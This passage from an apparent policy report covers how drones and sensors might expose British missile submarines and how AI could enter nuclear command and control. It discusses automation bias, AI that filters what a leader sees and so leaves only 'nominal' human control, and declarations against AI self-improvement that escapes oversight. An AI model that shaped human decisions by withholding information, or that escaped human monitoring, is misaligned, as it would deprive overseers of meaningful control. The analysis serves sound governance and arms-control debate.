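Vehicles that could wait at such places already existed. Russell Wynn of the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton described a fleet of more than 40 marine robots. Thirty were gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, surface every few hours to send data and can stay at sea for many weeks. Newer propeller-driven vehicles could dive to 6,000 metres and occupy a choke point for weeks or months, and others might hibernate on station before switching on their sensors. A large deep-water vehicle cost around £1 million and a small surface one tens of thousands of pounds. By comparison, the research ship Discovery had cost £75 million to buy and cost at least £20,000 a day to run.

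Much of the interest at the conference was in sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of measurement into one picture. A faint magnetic anomaly means little by itself, but more if a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) picks up something in the same place. The sensors have to overlap in range and resolution, which is difficult because optical sensors work only over short distances while low-frequency sound carries for many kilometres. The computing was easier. Staff once read paper traces from SOSUS, the American network of seabed hydrophones that listened for Soviet submarines, but by 2016 a smartphone could do the analysis.

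The science journalist David Hambling covered more speculative methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake with artificial seal whiskers or by the faint magnetic field that moving salt water produces. An American company had won a second-phase contract to work on the magnetic method, and Hambling inferred that the first phase had succeeded. It may have, but a contract to build a detector doesn't show that it works at a useful range.

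### The objections

Paul Schulte, of Birmingham University and King's College London, doubted that drones could keep up with a submarine. Wynn's vehicles lasted for weeks because they moved at walking or running pace. The power needed to push a hull through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so going five times faster takes about 125 times the power. Schulte thought only a nuclear-powered drone could match an SSBN's speed and range, and that such a drone would be exceptionally expensive and have its own vulnerabilities.

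Audience members replied that American and Chinese drones could already keep up with a submarine unless it sped up, which would make it noisier. They added that no single drone had to chase it, because a network that included aircraft could hand the tracking from one craft to the next. That is a good answer on speed, but such a network relies on communication, which was another of Schulte's doubts. Brendan Hyland, whose company sells underwater radios, said that the radios typically sent 100 bits a second and reached about 40 metres through seawater. Sound reaches much further but carries little data, and a drone that surfaces to use a satellite may lose its target.

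Schulte also expected navies to respond with decoys, jamming and better ways to destroy drones. Other participants thought jamming would probably backfire, since a sudden burst of noise would reveal that a submarine was nearby. His point about geography is harder to answer. The best place to start tracking a British submarine is close to its base, but a hostile drone caught inside the 12-mile limit would cause a great stir in peacetime, and in a crisis the navy would quickly destroy it. The navy could also revive the Cold War practice of "delousing", or clearing away anything following a submarine. Gates made a related argument in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?* (*RUSI Journal*, 2016), that the physics of the underwater environment limits drones' ability to monitor SSBNs.

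Even finding the submarine would not be enough, because any American, British or French boat that survived could retaliate. Schulte asked whether an attacker could count on destroying all of them at the same moment. Nick Ritchie of the University of York agreed that Russia would find that risk unacceptable, especially in a crisis, when a British submarine might be ready to fire within 15 minutes.

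But Ritchie did not think this made the government's case for Trident sound. Ministers call Trident the "ultimate insurance", a claim that depends on an assured second strike. New ways of detecting submarines add operational doubts to the existing political doubts about whether deterrence works. In his view, Britain can still make a credible nuclear threat, but ministers cannot honestly say that it is certain to deter.

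Tom McKane, a former director general for security policy at the Ministry of Defence, saw "evolution" in the long-running contest between submarines and the technology used to detect them, and thought the size of the oceans still favoured submarines. He asked which other nuclear weapon system would give Britain a better second-strike capability. Nobody at the conference seems to have named one. The question is less of a challenge to British Pugwash, which had opposed replacing Trident since 2002, and it rests on the assumption that a detectable submarine is only less effective. UNA-UK argued that if submarines lost their stealth, basing nuclear weapons on them could be the riskiest option of all. A government that feared losing its only submarine at sea would have a reason to fire early.

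### Cyber attack

An enemy might also disable a submarine without finding it. Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester told the conference that most British nuclear systems have no meaningful connection to the internet but depend on networks and complex software that needs regular updates. He thought the most likely attack was malware planted during procurement or an update and built to activate under certain conditions. A hostile state would probably target the stealth, reactor or fire-control systems, so that the weapons failed or the boat had to return to port. An unauthorised launch was the worst case but less likely.

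Futter also worried about jammed or faked communications, which could make a crisis more dangerous, and about the theft of secrets from contractors. He said none of this required Britain to scrap Trident soon. BASIC later examined the submarines' networks and their exposure to attack in its report *Hacking UK Trident*.

### What the conference concluded

Naughton and Brixey-Williams report widespread agreement that the new technologies posed no immediate threat to Britain's SSBNs. Some participants thought they would not be a "make or break" threat to the new class either, but many argued that nobody should take invulnerability for granted and that "potential vulnerability" was a better term. British Pugwash's conference web page, *Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Future of SSBNs, September 2016 Conference*, uses stronger language, describing a need for "a radical discourse shift" towards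 "increasing vulnerabilities". The report's milder wording is the fairer summary, since the meeting ended with no clear consensus, according to BASIC's *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Future of SSBNs*.

Its best argument is that a navy can make only a handful of major changes to a submarine after building it, while the technology for hunting it may go through dozens or even hundreds of versions during the submarine's life. Heather Williams of King's College London said that states could respond with an arms race, arms control or adaptation, and that adaptation was often best. Participants thought a ban on the technologies was unrealistic because the same vehicles are used in oceanography and because compliance would be hard to verify, as it is with autonomous weapons.

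### The forecast ten years on

The ten years the workshop mentioned ended in May 2026, and nobody can yet sense the whole ocean. Experts still disagree about whether or when anyone will. Using a method from intelligence analysis for combining uncertain and conflicting judgements, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues concluded in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026). He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, improves detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

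Sanchez's method has the advantage of testing particular technologies, but it cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. The disagreement matters for Britain because its Dreadnought submarines, due to enter service in the early 2030s, should still be at sea in the 2050s.

Others expect change much sooner. Asia Times reports David Stupples's forecast that the oceans could be transparent by the mid-2030s. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, analysts at the think tank RUSI, on Chinese articles that describe an AI system able to cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Black and Kaushal say such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the target's signature. City St George's, University of London, published an article in September 2025 on turning ordinary internet cables into sensors by measuring tiny strains in their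 optical fibres.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the sceptical case, which MPs heard in February 2026. John Aitken, a retired commodore who now works for the defence company Thales, called the invulnerability of Britain's Vanguard-class SSBNs "absolutely unchallenged". He had hunted them in exercises and found them "disappointingly quiet", and he said that warming water is shortening detection ranges. Asked whether AI might one day make any submarine detectable, Peter Roberts of the University of Exeter said this would take billions of sensors, at every depth and all in constant communication.

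Roberts's figure is plausible for covering all the world's oceans. With the 500-metre range used above, a single layer across the Atlantic alone would take about 100 million sensors. But the figure does not rule out Brixey-Williams's method, which needs sensors only at the choke points and some means of following the submarine afterwards. Brett Phaneuf, who builds large uncrewed submarines and so has a commercial reason to promote them, gave stronger evidence against that method. He told the MPs that power and communications were still the main problems, as Schulte had argued in 2016, and that batteries were close to their physical limits.

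Britain is nevertheless building the kind of network the workshop foresaw, to find other countries' submarines. The Royal Navy's Atlantic Bastion programme will connect ships, submarines, aircraft and drones through AI-powered acoustic detection, according to the UK government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* explains that contractors will own and run the drones and sensors in the first phase, Atlantic Net. Algorithms will sort the recordings and pass them to a naval operations centre. Later the navy will have its own uncrewed vessels.

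When the committee met, Roberts dismissed the programme as "vapourware" and Phaneuf thought it might be five or six years from working. Its first phase, at least, has moved faster. The Royal Navy (2026) announced in April that it had spent four months assessing seabed listening devices and uncrewed vessels. Allison's *British robot sailboats test submarine picket line* (2026) reports that six small robotic sailboats with hydrophones tested an acoustic picket line in September. On 10 November, the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) announced a framework agreement for Ocean Infinity Solutions to deliver Atlantic Net. The head of the navy said the network would be operational within months, according to Allison's *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* (2026).

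How well it will work is uncertain. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warns that Atlantic weather will be hard on light drones, that the volume of data may be overwhelming, and that Russia could find and attack much of the hardware. SOSUS, by contrast, stayed secret until after the Cold War.

Naval officers now talk about submarines in terms close to the 2016 report's "potential vulnerability". At a 2026 conference covered by the UK Defence Journal, Captain James Lovell of the Royal Navy denied that submarines were dying but said they might lose some of their freedom to manoeuvre as more platforms entered the water. Rear Admiral Paul Flos of the Netherlands said the main aim of NATO's Digital Ocean project was "to make the sea transparent". They were speaking mostly about attack submarines, which have to go where the enemy is, whereas an SSBN can choose quieter water.

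The ministry says Atlantic Net is meant partly to protect Britain's deterrent, presumably by detecting Russian submarines that try to follow the Trident submarines. The 2016 report had warned that even the perception that a state was deploying such systems against another's nuclear forces could provoke dangerous reactions. For now the risk seems limited, because Russia keeps its missile submarines mainly in a defended area in the far north. But Aitken told the MPs that Britain should be putting pressure on Russian submarines in the Norwegian Sea and the High North, much closer to the missile submarines Russia depends on for a second strike.

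## AI in nuclear command and control, 2024 to 2026

A government that would fire early for fear of losing its nuclear forces has less time to check a warning. Software that reads sensors quickly seems to give back some of that time. But *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how fear of being left behind could lead a state to automate more of its nuclear forces. That fear might also lead it to adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming missiles land.

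Since 2024 British Pugwash has organised talks on AI in nuclear command and control, published articles by students and young professionals, and promoted other organisations' meetings. It does not seem to have issued its own policy on the subject.

### Where AI could enter

AI could be used at several stages of nuclear command and control. In early warning, satellites and radars look for missile launches, and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following explicit rules) could help detect them. At the next stage, assessment, officers decide whether the signal is an attack and who is behind it. A peer told the House of Lords in April 2024 that AI could improve detection and help analysts compare intelligence from different sources (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

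Software could then advise a leader by proposing targets or ranking the options. If the leader decides to fire, AI could also help officials turn the decision into an order, prove that the order is genuine and get it to the crews.

In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima, Herb Lin of Stanford University (2025) rates AI's ability to combine large volumes of varied information as potentially transformational. He expects AI to add little to attack warning, where physics limits what the sensors can detect, and doubts that it will give anyone more confidence about an adversary's intentions.

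AI also cannot solve what he calls the "test tape" problem. In November 1979, test data designed to look like a real Soviet attack got into the American warning system and appeared on live screens. A more capable program inside the system would have had the same false data to work with, so only knowledge from outside the system could reveal the mistake.

### An illustration: why most alarms would be false

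Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over a million days one would expect a single attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

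0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly change this figure. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 9%. Adding a second detector of the same quality would help far more. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated, an alarm from both would be real about 99% of the time. But two programs that rely on the same satellite, or learned from the same data, could easily make the same mistake on the same day.

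The result also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack that day to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the original detector would be real about 91% of the time. So somebody has to judge how likely the other side is to attack, and Lin doubts AI will improve that kind of judgement.

Nobody would know the detector's error rate in a crisis very well either. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals. Engineers could count false alarms through decades of peace and still get the wrong rate for a crisis.

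### Keeping the final say but losing control

Many governments have promised to keep a "human in the loop", so that a person takes part in the decision. International Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) explains why this may not be enough. The workshop, held on 13 July 2026, brought together 20 specialists from fields including computer science, physics, law and industry. Its report reflects their range of views rather than a consensus.

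One danger they discussed is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Some American staff reportedly relied too much on the Maven targeting system before the Minab school strike. An officer may find it very hard to overrule a warning system they have seen perform well for years, particularly if it cannot explain its conclusion.

Software can also shape a decision by determining what the decision-maker sees. Lin asks what "in the loop" would mean if the American president's only source of information were screens driven by GPT. The president would still give the order, but the program would have selected the facts and perhaps the options. If it left out a reason for doubt, the president might have no way of knowing.

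The third danger is lost time. AI may process data faster, but people could need all the time it saves to check its output. Commanders could also come to expect quicker decisions because the analysis arrives sooner. A leader with a few minutes to accept or reject a recommendation has what the workshop's report calls "nominal" control.

According to the report, control is meaningful only if decision-makers understand the system, can challenge it, have independent assessments to compare it with, and have the authority and time to say no. This standard is more demanding than the one Presidents Xi and Biden accepted when they agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Hardly anyone defends letting AI make those decisions, and the agreement doesn't restrict its use in the stages before them.

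### British Pugwash's talks and articles

SYP-UK, the student wing, held its conference on AI, peace and security at King's College London in January 2024. According to British Pugwash's *Review of the 7th Annual SYP Conference*, many of the presentations dealt with nuclear weapons, and several speakers saw uses for AI in reducing the danger. Syeda Saba Batool thought AI could help nuclear inspectors analyse large amounts of varied data, provided its use was transparent. Jingjie He agreed that AI could improve the satellite monitoring of treaties but warned that a state could undermine this monitoring by corrupting the software's training data.

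Five articles appeared that September in *AI*, a collection edited by Gill and Street (2024). Mariam Mumladze, an international relations student in Tbilisi, wrote about dual use, the problem that the same technology can serve peaceful and military purposes. At an SYP-UK webinar in March, she had spoken about adapting existing arms control frameworks to this problem in nuclear deterrence, according to British Pugwash's *Video of SYP-UK Webinar* (2024).

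Existing frameworks are a natural starting point, since inspectors have long dealt with nuclear material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. But software is harder to inspect than uranium, which can be weighed, or missiles, which can be counted, because anyone can copy a program or change its function with an update. The Rome participants later took a similar view, that arms control offered useful lessons but its models would not transfer directly to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology developed largely by private companies.

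Océane Van Geluwe, who worked on nuclear safety qualification, warned against exaggerating what AI can do and wanted flexible regulation that could keep up with the technology. AI has become much more capable since then, so it is harder to argue that its abilities are exaggerated in general. Her warning still applies to nuclear crises, where there is little experience to learn from and officials who overestimate a system are more likely to defer to it.

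British Pugwash also invited established scholars, including James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. On 8 April 2024 he discussed entanglement, escalation and how new technology affects nuclear decisions, according to British Pugwash's *Video of Webinar with Dr James Acton, 8th April @ 6pm*. Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment or are hard to tell apart. If a satellite serves both, an enemy might attack it to win a conventional battle, and its owner might think a nuclear strike was about to follow. AI that helped only conventional forces could therefore still contribute to a nuclear crisis.

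Tom Sauer, a Belgian member of Pugwash, made a more hopeful argument in January 2025, summarised in British Pugwash's *Webinar video* (2025). He accepted that new technologies might destabilise the nuclear order and give governments new arguments for keeping nuclear weapons. But he thought that modern conventional weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, could deter attacks much as nuclear weapons do, and that threats to use them would be more credible because an attacker could at least try to spare civilians. Governments might then be willing to replace nuclear weapons with conventional ones.

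British Pugwash's *Annual Report of the Executive Committee 2024* notes that increasingly accurate conventional weapons might one day threaten nuclear forces, which could encourage nuclear states to adopt "use or lose" doctrines. Sauer's replacements for nuclear weapons could therefore make the remaining ones more dangerous, at least until every nuclear state had given them up.

The same annual report discusses AI under chemical and biological weapons but not in its account of nuclear developments. The committee recorded concerns that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire. It also saw a potential benefit, citing a research challenge, funded by Britain and the EU, on how AI could help the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. AI in nuclear command appears only in the report's lists of events, which suggests that in 2024 invited speakers and students addressed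 the subject more than the committee did.

### Hiroshima and Rome

Other organisations went further, and British Pugwash publicised their work. On 26 January 2025 International Pugwash held a webinar with two other Nobel Peace Prize winners, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture. British Pugwash's *'Autonomous Armageddon, Nuclear Weapons and AI'* repeats the organisers' description of "alarming dangers" almost word for word.

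Participants at the Hiroshima conference in November 2025 were more cautious. In *Working Group 6 Report*, which covers the conference's session on AI, SYP-UK board members Ibbotson and Bordin write that participants wanted a proper understanding of the different kinds of AI and their nuclear uses before advocating particular rules. They asked what a human in the loop does, and found that this depends on the task. They also wanted closer contact between senior policymakers and the managers of technical programmes. Lin had given a reason for such contact, arguing that policymakers ought to decide how nuclear forces use AI but programme managers are more likely to introduce it.

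The day after the Rome workshop, Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and people from the AI industry began a three-day assembly at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside the city. International Pugwash was an organising partner. The participants adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), which British Pugwash reproduced in full on its website with an invitation to sign.

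Its demands on nuclear command are fairly specific:

- An automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.
- States should adopt a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control.
- Nuclear states should carry out fail-safe reviews to make their forces less vulnerable to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.
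- They should lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from launch on warning.

The signatories also called for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI and for the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time. They opposed letting AI systems improve themselves automatically unless people could monitor and, if necessary, stop the process.

The proposed treaty depends on the word "reckless", which the declaration does not define, so a government could sign and then describe its own use of AI as careful. The demands for more time are clearer, and meeting them would reduce the pressure to use AI even if negotiators never agreed on how to define it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* adds that the nuclear and AI arms races need different instruments, because states can reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear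 stockpiles, while AI is already part of intelligence analysis and military planning.

### A firewall or a narrower ban

The declaration does not call for a complete separation of AI from nuclear weapons, whereas IPPNW wants a "permanent firewall" between them. In 2023, a House of Lords committee similarly recommended prohibiting AI in nuclear command, control and communications, Airforce Technology reported.

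Lin disagrees, arguing that many uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise are harmless or strengthen human control, and that only a narrow set are potentially catastrophic and must be avoided at all costs. Too little is known yet to judge a third group. Spell-checking emails at US Strategic Command is plainly harmless, while giving ChatGPT the launch codes would be dangerous. To sort the uses in between, he proposes six conditions that each reduce the risk, and provisionally applies them to the five main functions of nuclear command. These include "force management", which means keeping control of the weapons from day to day, and "force direction", which means preparing, authenticating and sending orders.

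| Condition | Force management | Monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are relatively low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses do similar work with AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People can check the output against facts | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
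| Operators can switch off the AI part | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Safeguards can limit the worst failures | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
| Lin's total out of six | 6 | About 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The low scores for decision-making and force direction are convincing, but some of the other scores look generous. An analyst who follows troop movements has time to review the AI's output, but an officer looking at an apparent missile launch may have only minutes. Planning also has high stakes, even though it happens long before a war, because the plans determine which options a leader has in a crisis. Lin presents the checklist as the start of a discussion, and monitoring and planning need the most discussion.

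Lin's better argument against the firewall is that nuclear command has never been isolated from other systems. It depends on commercial satellites and civilian infrastructure, and AI failures in conventional forces could affect it too. In 2008 an American cruiser shot down a satellite with a missile designed for missile defence, after software changes. The ship used Aegis, a highly automated combat system into which Lockheed Martin is now integrating AI. Lin imagines a scenario that a firewall around nuclear command would not prevent, in which a Chinese early-warning satellite detects an AI-driven launch from such a ship and the launch is interpreted as an attack on satellites.

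Still, a firewall has the advantage that officials cannot weaken it one harmless exception at a time. Lin's approach depends on programme managers assessing each use honestly while their governments compete, and on outsiders knowing what the uses are.

Lin thinks a verifiable international agreement on AI in nuclear command is unlikely, partly because states disagree about what counts as AI. He would try to lengthen decision times by limiting other weapons, such as those that attack satellites. The Rome workshop's report, however, argues that problems with verification should not delay agreement on basic norms, including the rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. States could do both, and a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons would be much easier to verify than a ban on software.

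### Britain's pledge and its secrecy

In March 2023 Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, assured the Lords that the British government would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). In February 2025 Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was under way to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications, who was doing it, and whether the government had commissioned research on high-risk uses.

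Lord Coaker confirmed in a written answer that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way, but did not say who was doing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He said only the prime minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, repeated the pledge, and declined to give any detail about command and control. Luke Pollard gave much the same reply in March 2026 to a question about AI safeguards on the submarines, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

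These answers are a narrower commitment than the UK Defence Journal headline *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* suggests. A prime minister could personally authorise every launch, as the policy requires, while relying on AI to determine whether an attack was happening. The American commitment that Lin quotes is more specific, since it requires a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Lin doubts that even this guarantees adequate human judgement.

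Because Britain's nuclear weapons are at sea, a prime minister has less need to decide before incoming missiles land. This makes the pledge easier to keep, provided that the submarine on patrol stays hidden. Keeping the weapons at sea does not protect against another country's false alarm.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details of the warning and communications systems could help an attacker. But ministers could say which functions they will never give to AI, and they could do so without revealing how the system works. The public currently cannot tell whether Britain uses AI only to schedule maintenance or also to assess warnings.

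British Pugwash has argued for more parliamentary scrutiny of the nuclear programme, though not because of AI. *The Compelling Case for Parliament to Scrutinise the UK's Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), which it published with the Nuclear Education Trust, concentrates on cost, safety and secrecy. In 2023, the cost of the ten-year equipment plan of the body that oversees most nuclear spending had risen by 62% to £99.5 billion. Submarine patrols were lasting around six months, although the fleet's designers had expected them to last three.

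They want the Commons Defence Committee to hold an inquiry, and note that it examined the Trident programme every year from 1986 to 1994. Barwick and Street had proposed holding such an inquiry every year. When asked a similar question in September 2025, Pollard cited an update on the main nuclear programmes and a guide for parliamentarians, according to Parallel Parliament. A committee can question the people in charge instead of relying on what the ministry chooses to publish. An inquiry would also be a sensible place to ask about AI, in private if necessary.

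Since March 2026 British Pugwash has been able to raise the subject regularly at Westminster through the All-Party Parliamentary Forum on Global Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control, for which it and the Nuclear Education Trust provide the secretariat. The forum's six patrons come from four parties. Nine parliamentarians attended its first meeting, on 24 March, which was about the coming review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to British Pugwash's *The 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2026), Alice Spilman of BASIC briefly suggested that Britain could support work on AI and emerging technologies, particularly to maintain human control over nuclear operations, but none of the recorded questions were about her suggestion.

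The second meeting, on 29 June, reviewed the conference, which had ended without agreement. British Pugwash's *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) records a discussion of nuclear risk reduction that covered crisis communications and transparency, but does not mention AI. The third, on 20 October, considered British and European nuclear policy in light of changes in French, American and NATO doctrine. British Pugwash does not mention AI in its short account of that meeting either, though someone may have raised it in discussion.
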